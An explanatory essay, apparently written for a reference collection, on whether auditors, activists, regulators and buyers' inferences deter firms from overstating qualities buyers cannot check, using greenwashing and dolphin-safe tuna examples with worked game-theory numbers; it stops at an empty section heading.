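# Whether third-party monitoring deters firms from overstating quality that buyers cannot check

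## Quality claims that buyers cannot check

Firms often claim qualities that their customers cannot check, such as low factory emissions, fair pay for workers, or careful safety testing before launch. Economists call such a quality a credence attribute, meaning that buyers cannot verify it before or after purchase. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate because making a claim costs almost nothing, while providing the quality may cost a lot. Overstatement is any communication that leads buyers to believe quality is higher than the firm knows it to be, even if every sentence in it is true. The usual remedy is a third-party monitor, which is anyone other than the seller and the buyer who checks claims, such as an activist, auditor, regulator, rating body, journalist, or user group. Economists disagree about how much such monitors help, and in some of their models monitoring leads firms to disclose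 less.

### Search, experience and credence

The classification goes back to the economist Phillip Nelson, who proposed its first two classes in 1970. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, called the style of a dress a search quality, because the buyer can judge it by inspection before paying, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna an experience quality, because the buyer can judge it only by buying and eating the tuna. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence quality. Whether the crew that caught the tuna spared the dolphins is a credence quality, because the buyer cannot tell even after years of eating the tuna.

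What stops a seller from lying differs from class to class. A shop that misdescribes its dresses gets visitors who look and leave. Nelson thought such a shop could exaggerate profitably only up to the cost of the buyer's trip, since a buyer who is already there may settle for a slightly worse dress. A buyer disappointed by a brand of tuna can stop buying it. Nelson thought this was a weaker deterrent that made only certain claims reliable, such as those the producer could make true at no cost to himself. The maker of Pepto-Bismol has no reason to lie about selling a stomach remedy, but would call it the most soothing one on the market even if it were the least. A claim to spare dolphins fails Nelson's test because sparing them costs money, and a buyer who never learns that the claim is false has no reason to stop buying the brand.

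Two literatures use the word "credence". *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), which reports a large laboratory experiment on such markets, separates them by what the buyer does not know. In the first, the buyer does not know what he needs and relies on an expert's diagnosis. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) identifies repair services as Darby and Karni's typical example. In the second, the buyer knows what he wants but observes neither what he gets nor the benefit he derives from it, as with organic food or low-emission electricity. Claims about emissions, labour and safety testing belong to the second literature. Results about mechanics apply to them only in part, because a mechanic can also cheat by selling unnecessary repairs, whereas a tuna cannery does not cheat buyers by protecting more dolphins than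 it claims.

### The firm's two decisions

A firm decides whether to invest in the quality and, separately, whether to claim it. Suppose that the quality costs 4, claiming is free, and a firm earns an extra 10 (the claim premium, G) when buyers believe its claim. As long as buyers believe firms' claims, the payoffs from the four combinations are as follows.

| | Claims the quality | Stays silent |
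|---|---|---|
| **Invests** | Honest claim: 10 − 4 = 6 | Unadvertised quality: −4 |
| **Does not invest** | Overstatement: 10 | No quality, no claim: 0 |

In the environmental case, Delmas and Burbano (2011) call the lower left cell greenwashing, which combines poor performance with positive communication about it. Some real firms occupy the upper right cell, although doing so looks irrational. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, cite interviews in which many managers of corporate responsibility programmes said they did little or nothing to promote their good works because they feared the public would find the promotion self-serving.

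Both papers hold the firm's actual performance fixed and study only what it communicates, so they explain movement between the columns of the table but not between the rows. This limits what a buyer can learn from them. A monitor who moves a firm from the lower left cell to the lower right has stopped it from overstating its performance but has not improved that performance.

### The market without a monitor

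If buyers trust a firm's quality claim, they pay a premium of 10 for it. A firm that spends 4 on quality and makes the claim earns 6, while a firm that makes it falsely earns 10, so every firm that cares only about money lies. Buyers can work this out, so they conclude that the claim carries no information and stop paying extra for it. A firm that invested would then spend 4 and get nothing back, so still nobody invests.

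Game theorists call this outcome an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. If the quality is worth 10 to buyers and costs 4 to supply, every sale without it wastes a possible gain of 6, which neither side can recover by acting alone.

Raising the premium through stronger demand for fair labour or clean power does not by itself make honesty more profitable than lying. With G at 100, the honest firm earns 96 and the liar earns 100. The difference is always the 4 that the liar saves, however large the premium.

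Suppose next that one firm in five invests regardless of what the market pays, because its owners care. All five make the claim, since claiming is free. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they will pay only for the average, which is a fifth of 10, or 2. Each liar earns 2, and the conscientious firm earns 2 − 4, a loss of 2. This outcome is called pooling, because good and bad firms make the same claim. In a separating outcome, buyers can tell the firms apart by their behaviour, which requires some act that the good firm is willing to perform and the bad firm is not.

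*Greenwashing Under Competition* uses game theory to study one firm that values social responsibility for its own sake and another that wants only profit. If advertising has little influence on buyers, the responsible firm can distinguish itself without extra effort. If the influence is moderate, the responsible firm has to spend more on visible good works than it otherwise would, purely to make imitation unprofitable. If the influence is strong, the profit-seeking firm greenwashes.

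Fuller models reach much the same conclusion as the small game. *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods* (Sheldon, 2016) describes one in which firms pay a fixed cost to enter a market, choose a quality and then compete on price. When buyers can see quality, two firms survive, one selling high quality and one low. When they cannot, two entrants could offer only the low-quality good, and competition would drive its price to zero, so neither would recover the cost of entry. One firm therefore remains and sells low quality at a monopoly price. A credible label for the high-quality good lets a second firm enter. The benefit to buyers depends on the entry cost, though. Without it, both firms survive even when quality is hidden, and labelling lets the low-quality seller raise its price too, which hurts poorer customers.

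In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) explain the prediction that experts such as mechanics and doctors will supply the lowest quality and charge for the highest, and that customers who foresee this may not buy at all. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) find no equilibrium without fraud in such a market, even when suppliers compete.

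People are somewhat more honest than these models predict. Kerschbamer and Sutter recount a field experiment in Athens in which researchers took 348 taxi rides, posing as passengers who did or did not know the city. Drivers overcharged the apparent foreigners in 23% of rides. In the other 77% they charged the correct tariff for the route, although they kept the whole fare and were very unlikely to meet the passenger again. Drivers also cheated passengers who did not know the city by taking longer detours, but this effect was fairly small. A model in which only money counts therefore probably overstates how much lying to expect, though it still shows the direction of the financial incentive.

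Buyers who cannot check quality cannot, on their own, punish a false claim by shopping elsewhere, as they can when tuna tastes bad. McCluskey, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Organic Foods*, concludes that high-quality credence goods reach the market only where there are both repeat purchases and third-party monitoring. Future sales give the seller something to lose, and buyers learn from the monitor when to stop buying. Vasconcelos (2025) models the same market as a repeated game among producers, consumers and regulators. In this model, too, honest labelling depends on how often inspectors visit and how much reputation a producer loses by cheating.

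### What a monitor can prove

Firms mislead in several ways, and they leave a monitor with very different amounts to work with.

False statements are the easiest claims for a monitor to catch. If a farm sells food as "organic" but used prohibited pesticides, an inspector can prove the claim false with spraying records or a soil sample. Firms seem to know this. Szerena Szabo and Jane Webster interviewed marketers and consultants on green campaigns, and they describe one type of firm that greenwashes deliberately. Smith School of Business' *The Many Shades of Greenwashing* puts outright falsehood at under one per cent of such firms' cases. Claims that nobody can verify are far more common.

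Selective disclosure means reporting true good news while withholding known bad news. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) describes firms that publish their relatively benign impacts, which makes them look transparent while masking their true performance. Lyon and Maxwell treat this as the essence of greenwash and cite an example from a list campaigners compiled in 2003. The cruise line Royal Caribbean advertised its advanced wastewater treatment, which it had installed only on the 3 of its 26 ships that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

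Their other example is a voluntary greenhouse gas register run by the US Department of Energy. Participating electric utilities reported reductions between 1995 and 2003, while their actual emissions rose and those of utilities outside the programme fell. This was legal because the rules let a company report individual successful projects and leave out its total. To prove selective disclosure, a monitor needs the missing figure and some reason to think the firm had it. A cruise line plainly knows how its own ships treat sewage, but a manufacturer that never measured a distant supplier's emissions may have nothing to withhold, and outsiders cannot tell its silence from concealment.

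A monitor cannot test a vague claim such as "kind to the planet" or "most soothing", because no measurement could refute it. The monitor can show that the firm has offered no evidence, but not that the claim is untrue. Estimates of how often firms overstate quality therefore depend heavily on whether they count such language. TerraChoice, whose reports Lyon and Maxwell use, examined 1,018 products with environmental claims in North American stores in 2007 and judged that all but one made claims that were false or risked misleading. The most common fault, found in 57% of the products, was to call a product green because of one or a few attributes, such as recycled content in paper, while ignoring its effects on energy, water and forests. The count is open to question because "risked misleading" is a broad category and TerraChoice was an environmental marketing firm. It is still compatible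 with the figure of under one per cent, since TerraChoice observed that these "hidden trade-off" claims are usually not false.

A firm that invests selectively spends on the aspects of quality that outsiders see and neglects those they do not. *Bad Greenwashing, Good Greenwashing* (Wu, Zhang and Xie, 2020) takes up the critics' complaint that companies concentrate on conspicuous good works and slack off on unobservable ones. Buyers infer the rest of the firm's quality from its visible spending, so the spending itself acts as a claim about quality. A monitor may find that every statement is accurate and every advertised project is real. She can then only inspect the neglected aspects and publish what she finds, and if she does so regularly, those aspects become visible too.

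### Kinds of monitor

Monitors differ in what they can see, what they can do about it and who pays them. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, but there are many exceptions.

| Monitor | Can see | Can impose | Paid by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activist group | Public records, leaks, conditions visible from outside | Bad publicity, boycotts | Donors and members |
| Auditor or certifier | Sites and records that the firm opens | Refusal of a certificate or a clean report | Usually the firm under review |
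| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Fines, orders, prosecution | Taxpayers, sometimes industry fees |
| Rating body | Published reports, answers to questionnaires | A low score | Investors, subscribers or the rated firms |
| Journalist | Documents, sources inside the firm | Publicity | Readers and advertisers |
| User group | The product in use | Complaints, warnings to other buyers | Members, often in unpaid time |

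No row in the table combines full access, heavy penalties and independence from the firm, although a well-funded regulator comes close. Activists have the least access but choose their targets freely. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, a group of activists staged mock Academy Awards for greenwash and gave the top prize to the oil company BP for advertising its renewable energy under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". Lyon and Maxwell report that Exxon, then among the loudest sceptics of climate change, attracted less of their attention. The activists were punishing BP's claim more than its environmental record. Activists could still do some good. *Saints and Markets* (Feddersen and Gilligan, 2001) shows in a formal model that an activist who supplies information can sustain a market in which firms differ on a credence attribute, which buyers never observe themselves.

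Certifiers can inspect a firm's premises, and the firm pays for the inspection. The US Department of Agriculture notes that organic producers could not obtain a higher price without labels, and that the higher price has to cover the cost of certification as well as the more expensive farming. User groups are at the opposite extreme. They are independent of the firm but can check almost nothing about credence attributes, since using a product does not reveal them.

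Outside monitors need information to examine. Vanessa Burbano, who studies greenwashing, told Columbia Business School that once firms report data, whether voluntarily or under compulsion, watchdogs can hold them to it. Sheldon adds that even with better access to information, whoever decides which attribute a label measures may choose badly or have interests of their own. An honest label can therefore certify the wrong attribute. He cites the expert committee behind the 2015 US dietary guidelines, whose critics accused it of neglecting evidence on saturated fat and pointed to members' possible conflicts of interest.

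Opinion is divided on how monitoring affects firms' claims. The deterrence view holds that a firm stops overstating when the expected loss from getting caught exceeds what it saves by not investing. A second view holds that firms disclose because they keep records. If buyers know that a firm has measured its own performance, they read silence as bad news, so the firm discloses before anyone catches it. A more pessimistic view predicts that monitoring will make even good firms say less, because the monitor punishes only those that speak. Some economists would tolerate a certain amount of overstatement because firms seeking undeserved credit still do some of the visible good works that earn it. A fifth view holds that a monitor that depends on the firm for its fee will not deter it.

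## The view that a large enough expected penalty deters overstatement

On the deterrence view, a firm that overstates quality is gambling. It keeps the premium if nobody checks, but loses it and pays a penalty if a monitor exposes the claim. A monitor can therefore deter overstatement without catching most false claims, as long as overstating loses money on average.

The idea comes from the economics of crime. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the gain from an offense against the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. Detection and punishment can then substitute for each other, since a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 1,000 has the same expected cost as a one-in-five chance of a fine of 500. Inspectors cost money, while a fine only transfers it, so the cheapest policy would be to check rarely and fine heavily.

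### Punishment by publicity

Campaigners cannot fine anyone, and many of the practices they object to are legal, so Becker's argument does not obviously cover credence attributes. Feddersen and Gilligan (2001) filled this gap with a model in which an activist informs consumers about such an attribute. The information can change what consumers buy, which gives firms a reason to change how they produce, although in some equilibria only some firms do.

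The activist can also raise the market's total welfare. In the example of a quality worth 10 that costs 4, each sale without that quality wastes 6, and the activist would help recover some of this loss. According to *Watching the Watchers* (2019), the activist in this model is biased towards environmental protection and can send consumers misleading messages, so buyers have to allow for the activist's motives as well as the firm's.

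The welfare result does not always hold. *Strategic Activism in an Uncertain World* (van der Made, 2020) studies an interest group that threatens to tell consumers about a firm's damaging technology unless the firm adopts a clean one. The group does not know what the clean technology would cost, and the firm does not know how much the group cares. A group that cares a lot can signal this, which makes the firm more likely to comply, although it sometimes still refuses. Consumers gain from the group's activity, but total welfare falls unless the clean technology is likely to be cheap. The group tends to target firms for which the change is probably cheap, which van der Made finds somewhat reassuring.

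*Government Standards, Activists, and the Prospects for Self-Regulation* (Volden and Wiseman 2015) models a government that announces either a low or a high standard but can enforce only the low one. A firm then chooses its quality, and an activist decides whether to pay for an investigation and publish the result. If consumers cannot observe quality and there is no activist, the firm always makes the low-quality product, whichever standard the government announced. The threat of an investigation can lead it to choose high quality instead, especially if the activist is zealous, the brand is strong or consumers are sceptical. A high official standard also helps, even though nobody enforces it, because consumers value high quality more once the government has endorsed it.

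Volden and Wiseman give the example of the tuna brand Starkist. In the 1980s the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, publicised images of dolphins dying in Starkist's fishing operations and launched a boycott. Accidentally killing dolphins was legal, and Starkist's parent company, Heinz, had never explicitly claimed that its tuna was dolphin-safe. The campaign still hurt the company's business because the pictures clashed with the wholesome image it had cultivated.

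### Two thresholds

How much monitoring it takes to stop a lie depends on what the firm could do instead. Take again a firm whose claim earns a premium (G) of 10 if buyers believe it, and add a penalty (L) of 15. Suppose for now that buyers believe every claim that no monitor has exposed. With probability q the monitor catches a liar, who then forfeits the 10 and pays the 15. On average a lie earns

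(1 − q) × 10 − q × 15 = 10 − 25q,

or G − q(G + L) in general.

A firm that cannot afford the quality can stay silent and earn nothing, so it stops lying when q reaches G/(G + L) = 10/25 = 0.40, where the expected payoff from lying falls to zero. A firm that can buy the quality at a cost (c) of 4 earns 6 from an honest claim, so it invests once q reaches c/(G + L) = 4/25 = 0.16.

| Detection probability | A lie earns | An honest claim earns | Firm that can buy the quality for 4 | Firm that cannot afford it |
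|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.5 | 6 | Lies | Lies |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 6 | Invests | Lies |
| 0.50 | −2.5 | 6 | Invests | Stays silent |

The best argument for deterrence is that a monitor that would expose only one lie in six can change how a firm produces, even though the buyer never observes quality directly. At a detection probability of 0.30, every firm that can provide the quality for less than 7.5 does so. The monitor would still find many lies among the remaining firms and might wrongly conclude that its work had no effect.

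A higher premium moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. If G doubles to 20, firms that cannot afford the quality keep lying until q reaches 0.57, but firms that can afford it invest once q reaches 0.11. A higher premium therefore encourages honesty only when there is a monitor, and only among firms that can afford the quality, because they then have more to lose by lying.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, reach the same condition in a different setting. A lender scores applicants on features that they can earn or fake, and audits some of them. An applicant stops faking when the chance of detection, multiplied by everything at stake, is at least as large as the saving from faking. In their worked example, approval is worth 1 to an applicant and getting caught costs a further 1, so the stakes are 2. Earning a credential costs 0.6,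 while inventing assets costs 0.2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of inventing assets is 0.3, so the applicant cheats. If it detects 40%, that cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. If earning the credential costs more than approval is worth, detection drives the applicant away instead, just as it stops a firm that cannot afford the quality from making a claim.

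Firms also differ in how much they have to lose. At a detection probability of 0.25, a firm that cannot afford the quality stops lying only if its penalty is at least 30. A famous brand may face a loss of that size, but a supplier unknown to shoppers probably does not. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an auditor that checks every firm at the same rate usually does best to deter those with the most to lose and tolerate cheating by the rest, because deterring the last few costs too much.

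In the same model, an applicant who can cheat in several ways stops cheating only when the auditor has made every profitable method too risky. Likewise, a cannery that stops lying about dolphins would probably still overstate by calling its tuna "ocean-friendly". The thresholds apply only to claims that a monitor can prove false, and the probability of detection for such a vague phrase is close to zero, so no realistic penalty would deter it.

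### When buyers stop believing

Once buyers pay only for average quality, each false claim lowers the premium for every firm. This makes lying less profitable too, so false claims limit their own spread. Suppose that the detection probability is 0.25 and that many firms cannot afford the quality. At a premium of 10, a lying firm earns 3.75 on average, so some of these firms lie. As more of them lie, the premium falls until it reaches 5. A lying firm then earns 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 15 = 0 on average, so no more firms start lying. Honest firms still earn 5 − 4 = 1 and stay in the market, although they would have earned 6 without the liars.

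At a detection probability q of 0.20, lying remains profitable until the premium falls to 3.75, which is less than the 4 that quality costs, so honest firms stop investing. Buyers then stop paying for claims altogether, even though 0.20 is above the threshold of 0.16. When there are many would-be liars, investment is profitable only once q reaches c/(c + L), which is 4/19, or about 0.21. A monitor that assumed that buyers were trusting would therefore check too little.

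### False alarms

Monitors sometimes punish honest firms by mistake. A laboratory mixes up two soil samples, or a campaigner misreads a list of suppliers. If this happens to an honest claim with probability f, the honest firm is gambling too. It earns 10 − 4 − 25f on average, while a liar earns 10 − 25q. Investing is better than lying only if

(q − f)(G + L) ≥ c.

Deterrence depends on how much more often the monitor punishes liars than honest firms. If the false-alarm probability is 0.05, q must reach 0.21, rather than 0.16, before the firm invests.

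Investing in the quality and claiming it honestly must also earn the firm more than staying silent. Once f exceeds 0.24, 25f exceeds 6, and the firm neither invests in the quality nor claims it. A firm that has already invested, and cannot recover the cost of 4, keeps claiming the quality until f reaches 0.40. Raising the penalty makes this problem worse. With L at 30, a firm that has not yet invested decides not to once f exceeds 0.15.

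More checking usually means more false alarms, because each check is another chance for a mistake. If a monitor punishes honest firms half as often as dishonest ones, the firm invests only when the detection probability is between 0.32 and 0.48. Below that range the firm earns more by lying, and above it by staying silent. If the monitor punishes honest firms more than 60% as often as dishonest ones, the range disappears and no amount of checking leads the firm to invest. A larger penalty cannot restore the range, because it lowers both ends in the same proportion, so the monitor has to become more accurate.

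Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also assume that false accusations rise with the number of audits. They find that the lender's decisions are usually most accurate at the lowest audit rate that deters faking. Above that rate, there is nobody left to deter, so extra audits only increase the number of honest applicants who are accused.

False accusations also weaken Becker's case for rare audits and heavy fines. A planner who counts the harm to the wrongly accused, and thinks it grows faster than the penalty, prefers milder penalties and more audits. A lender that bears none of that harm would still choose the heaviest penalty allowed and as few audits as possible. If the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the planner's best penalty does not depend on how much a cheat would gain, so when cheating becomes more tempting, the planner should audit more often and keep the penalty the same.

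### When the monitor also chooses

So far we have assumed that the probability of detection is fixed. The political scientist George Tsebelis objected to this assumption in 1989. Police officers, regulators and activists respond to what offenders do, so heavier penalties may not reduce offending.

The standard illustration is the inspection game. Suppose a monitor assigns its inspectors before it knows which firms will lie. Each check costs the monitor 2 and always exposes a lie. Catching a lie is worth 10 to the monitor because it prevents harm of 10 to buyers. The firms cannot afford to produce high quality, so they choose between lying about it and staying silent.

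| | Monitor checks | Monitor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm lies** | Firm −15, monitor −2 | Firm 10, monitor −10 |
| **Firm stays silent** | Firm 0, monitor −2 | Firm 0, monitor 0 |

The monitor can check or not, and a firm can lie or not, but none of the four combinations is stable. A monitor that always checked would waste its effort because no firm would lie, but if it never checked, every firm would lie and checking would become worthwhile. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize.

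The monitor is willing to check some firms and skip others only if the two options cost it the same. A check costs 2, and skipping one costs 10 times the share of firms that lie, so that share must be 20%. This share doesn't depend on the penalty, which affects only the firms' payoffs. Firms are willing to mix lies with silence only when the monitor checks 40% of them. If the penalty doubles to 30, lying becomes unprofitable at a lower rate of checking, so the monitor cuts its checks from 40% to 25% of firms, and 20% of firms still lie.

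In this game, lying falls when checks become cheaper or when the monitor cares more about catching liars. If a check costs 1 instead of 2, the share of liars drops to 10%. The penalty does matter if the monitor benefits from it. A regulator that cared only about the fines it kept would value a catch at 15 under the old penalty and 30 under the new one, so the share of liars would fall from 13% to 7%.

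### Committing in advance

A monitor can avoid this outcome by fixing its rate of checking in advance, provided that firms believe it will keep to that rate. Suppose a law requires a regulator to inspect 41 of every 100 firms, chosen at random. Lying now loses money on average, so firms that would otherwise lie stay silent. The inspections cost the regulator 0.82 per firm, whereas checks and undetected lies together cost it an average of 2 per firm in the inspection game. A heavier penalty also becomes useful again, because it lets the regulator inspect fewer firms. With L at 30, inspecting just over a quarter of them is enough.

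The promise is hard to keep because once firms believe it, the inspectors find nothing and every visit looks like a waste of 2. A regulator free to reconsider would skip visits to save the money, and some firms, expecting this, would go back to lying. The rule therefore has to bind the regulator even when its inspections keep finding nothing. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give published audit criteria and checks required by statute as examples. Secret audits generally deter less in their model, because people respond to the amount of checking they expect and may underestimate it.

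Some monitors would not want to make such a promise. A newspaper that valued a scoop at 10 and did not care about the harm would gain nothing from a market without liars. It would do best to check just under 40% of firms, because all firms would then keep lying and it could expose every one it checked. Monitors paid by the firm have a different reason to let lies stand, since they may lose a client by reporting them.

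*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out how to design such a commitment. One of its examples is the US Supplemental Security Income programme, which pays benefits only to people who report less than $2,000 in countable assets. The auditor announces how often it will check each possible report. People whose honest report would earn them little then exaggerate, while those entitled to more tell the truth. With committed audits, a heavier penalty or a cheaper check never leaves the auditor or society worse off. This result assumes that audits never punish an honest report, so it does not contradict the case for milder penalties when monitors make mistakes.

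Das and colleagues also show that a small change in the audit rate near the threshold can greatly change the auditor's payoff. In one of their examples, an honest low report earns 1, while a false high report earns 2, minus a penalty of 4 if the auditor checks it. Checking a quarter of high reports makes the two options equally good. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent people do whatever is worst for the auditor, so at exactly that rate everyone with a low entitlement lies and the auditor's payoff is 0.25. If the auditor checks very slightly more often, they all tell the truth and its payoff jumps to nearly 1.88, so a sensible auditor would set the rate somewhat above the threshold to allow for error.

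Another way to save on audits is to reduce what people can gain by lying. Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, studies a regulator that taxes a risky activity, relies on producers' reports about it, and commits to random audits to keep those reports honest. The more of the activity the regulator permits, the more it has to spend on audits. When audits are expensive, it should therefore tax the activity more heavily.

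### Investors who punish exposed exaggeration

In the inspection game, a claim is either true or false, but firms can also exaggerate by degrees. *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024) models companies that do this to attract investors, who prefer green companies but see only a rating agency's environmental score. A company can raise its score by cutting emissions or by communicating, even misleadingly. The agency's research then gradually moves the score back towards the truth, and sometimes a public controversy corrects it suddenly. Investors demand a higher return from companies whose scores have been corrected in the past.

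A company in this model decides whether to greenwash by comparing costs and timing. Communication raises its score at once, but the effect fades as the truth comes out, while emission cuts take longer to raise the score and have a lasting effect. If a company discounts the future at 10% a year and misleading communication loses its effect on the score at 50% a year, the company greenwashes when cutting emissions costs more than five times as much as communicating, per unit of effort. If the truth comes out twice as fast, the company greenwashes only when cutting emissions costs more than ten times as much.

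The investors' penalty does not appear in this condition. It reduces how much companies exaggerate but does not determine whether they do, probably because it grows with the square of the exposed gap, so a very small exaggeration brings almost no penalty. In the simpler game, any lie brings the full penalty of 15, and a large enough penalty can stop lying altogether. Penalties that rise with the size of the offence may be fairer, but firms can still exaggerate mildly under them.

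The penalty still helps in the model by shifting the company's effort from communication to cutting emissions, though total effort, measured by its marginal cost, stays the same. It works better when controversies are frequent, because investors can punish only the exaggeration they find out about. More research by the rating agency adds little when investors already punish exaggeration heavily. Cartellier and colleagues also warn against scoring companies relative to the average, because each company then needs only to beat its peers. In their simulations, such scoring sharply reduces both emission cuts and communication.

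They compare the model with monthly data on 3,769 companies from December 2015 to December 2022. Average environmental communication was positive in nearly 99% of months, and companies tended to increase it after their environmental score had fallen. Both findings fit the model. However, greenwashing is unobservable, so the data do not show whether the penalty makes companies exaggerate less.

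## The view that firms are disciplined by records they are known to hold

In the deterrence models, somebody has to look for false claims. Other economists give buyers a larger role. If buyers know that a cannery logs every dolphin that dies in its nets, they can ask for the log, and if the cannery refuses, they can guess roughly what the log contains. The cannery then has a reason not to overstate its record even if no outsider ever sees the log.

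### Reading silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the underlying argument in 1981, and economists call it unravelling. Suppose that five canneries keep accurate logs, and that buyers who saw the logs would pay 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for their tuna. If all five keep their logs private, buyers pay the average, which is 6. The canneries with tuna worth 10 and 8 would earn more by publishing, so they do. Buyers now know that the remaining tuna is worth 6, 4 or 2 and pay 4 for it, so the cannery with tuna worth 6 publishes too. The average for the other two is then 3, so the cannery with tuna worth 4 also publishes. Only the worst cannery keeps its log private, and buyers pay it 2 because they can infer what its tuna is worth.

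The argument depends on several assumptions that often fail in real markets. One is that publishing costs nothing. If it costs 1.5, the cannery worth 4 would keep only 2.5 after publishing, which is less than the 3 it gets by staying silent alongside the worst cannery. Both then stay silent, so buyers cannot tell them apart.

The view also assumes that a firm can withhold its evidence but cannot forge it. If forgery were easy, the worst cannery would publish a spotless log, and the log would be no more credible than any other unsupported claim. Buyers therefore still need an auditor, a court or some other third party to make published figures trustworthy.

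Buyers also have to notice that something is missing and assume the worst. A shopper who never thinks about dolphins will not pay less for a tin of tuna without a dolphin-safe label. Even attentive buyers may not hold silence against a firm with an excellent reputation. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites Luca and Smith, who found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. It also cites Bederson and colleagues, who found that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while others with fairly good ratings did, to stand out from worse ones. Applicants presumably already know which schools are at the top. Buyers rarely know that much about credence attributes such as emissions or labour conditions, so this exception probably matters less for them.

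Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024), in *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, study managers who must decide whether to disclose before they know what outside news, which may be fake, will report. Their model has no equilibrium in which managers follow a fixed rule about what to disclose, so buyers find silence harder to interpret.

For credence attributes, the most doubtful assumption is that buyers know the firm has the evidence. A firm that measured its emissions and disliked the result can say it never measured them.

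### A claim first and the evidence later

De Bettignies, Liu and Robinson (2020) built a model around this excuse in *Nothing but the Truth*. A firm is either good or bad and cannot change. It first announces which it is, and nobody can verify the announcement. Then, with probability γ, called the signal availability, it privately receives a measurement that reveals its type, such as a figure for its emissions. A firm with a measurement can publish it, which lets buyers verify it, or say that it has none. Buyers then decide what to pay.

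| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p0 | Share of firms that are good, which buyers know | 0.5 |
| Vhh | Price for a known good firm that said it was good | 10 |
| Vhl | Price for a known good firm that said it was bad | 8 |
| Vll | Price for a known bad firm that admitted it | 6 |
| Vlh | Price for a known bad firm that said it was good | 4 |

The order of the prices reflects the assumptions that buyers prefer good firms to bad ones and honest firms to liars of the same type. A bad firm gets 4 if buyers recognise it as a liar and 6 if it admitted to being bad. This difference of 2 is the only punishment in the model, which has no inspector, fine or boycott.

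The model is easiest to solve from the end. A good firm that has a measurement publishes it and gets 10, because buyers would pay less if they were still unsure. A bad firm that has claimed to be good would get 4 if it published its measurement. It gets more than 4 if it says it has none, because buyers think it might be a good firm that couldn't obtain one. Every bad firm that has lied therefore says it has no measurement, and some good firms truthfully say the same.

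The excuse works better when more good firms need it. Take 100 firms, half of them good, and suppose all of them claim to be good. With γ at 0.2, 10 of the good firms publish figures and 40 cannot. Buyers therefore pay 6.67 to each of the 90 firms without figures, 40 of which are good. A bad firm that admitted to being bad would get 6, so all the bad firms lie. With γ at 0.5, only 25 good firms lack figures, so the price falls to 6 and lying no longer earns more than admitting the truth.

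With γ at 0.8, only 10 good firms lack figures. If all 50 bad firms still lied, the price would fall to 5 and they would do better by telling the truth. Some of them do, and the price returns to 6 when 20 bad firms are still lying, so each bad firm lies with probability 0.4. With γ at 0.9, the same reasoning gives 10 liars and a probability of 0.2.

| Signal availability (γ) | Good firms with figures | Good firms without figures | Bad firms that lie | Price without figures | Share of claims that are true |
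|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 6.67 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 6 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 83% |

The general condition balances two groups. Good firms without figures pull the price above Vll, and bad firms that lie pull it below. If every bad firm lies, the two effects cancel out when

(1 − γ) × p0 × (Vhh − Vll) = (1 − p0) × (Vll − Vlh).

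Solving for γ gives the threshold

γ* = 1 − [(1 − p0)/p0] × [(Vll − Vlh)/(Vhh − Vll)],

which in the example is 1 − 1 × 2/4 = 0.5. Up to the threshold, every bad firm lies. Above it, each lies with probability

(1 − γ) × [p0/(1 − p0)] × [(Vhh − Vll)/(Vll − Vlh)],

or 2(1 − γ) in the example. The price Vhl does not appear in either formula. It matters only because it is below Vhh, which gives good firms a reason not to deny their quality.

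Some lying remains at any γ below 1. If all bad firms told the truth, buyers would believe every claim, and a single bad firm could lie and collect 10.

The threshold is higher where most firms are good, because buyers are then more willing to believe that a firm without figures is good. If 80% of firms are good, γ* rises from 0.5 to 0.875. A larger reward for good firms also raises the threshold, to 0.8 when Vhh is 16. The result also depends heavily on buyers' dislike of liars. If buyers paid a known liar the same 6 as an honest bad firm, γ* would be 1 and every bad firm would lie as long as any good firm might lack figures. De Bettignies and colleagues assume this dislike and do not measure it. A buyer who cares only about a product's emissions has no obvious reason to pay less because the maker also lied about them.

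The model is closer to the deterrence view than it looks. Compared with an honest admission, a successful lie gains a firm 4 (the claim premium, G) and an exposed lie loses it 2 (the penalty, L). Lying stops being profitable when two-thirds of the claimants without figures are bad. This is G/(G + L), the same threshold that applied to the probability of detection, with buyers' suspicion in place of the monitor's inspection. That suspicion also produces something like a false alarm, because a good firm that really could not measure its emissions gets 6 instead of 10.

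A bad firm gains nothing by refusing to measure its own emissions. It would not publish the measurement anyway, and it cannot excuse this by saying it has no figures, because good firms have figures and publish them. This answers the objection that firms could escape discipline by not measuring. However, the objection still applies if firms do not know how good they are until they measure, because a firm that expects a poor result may then prefer not to find out.

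### The British emissions rule

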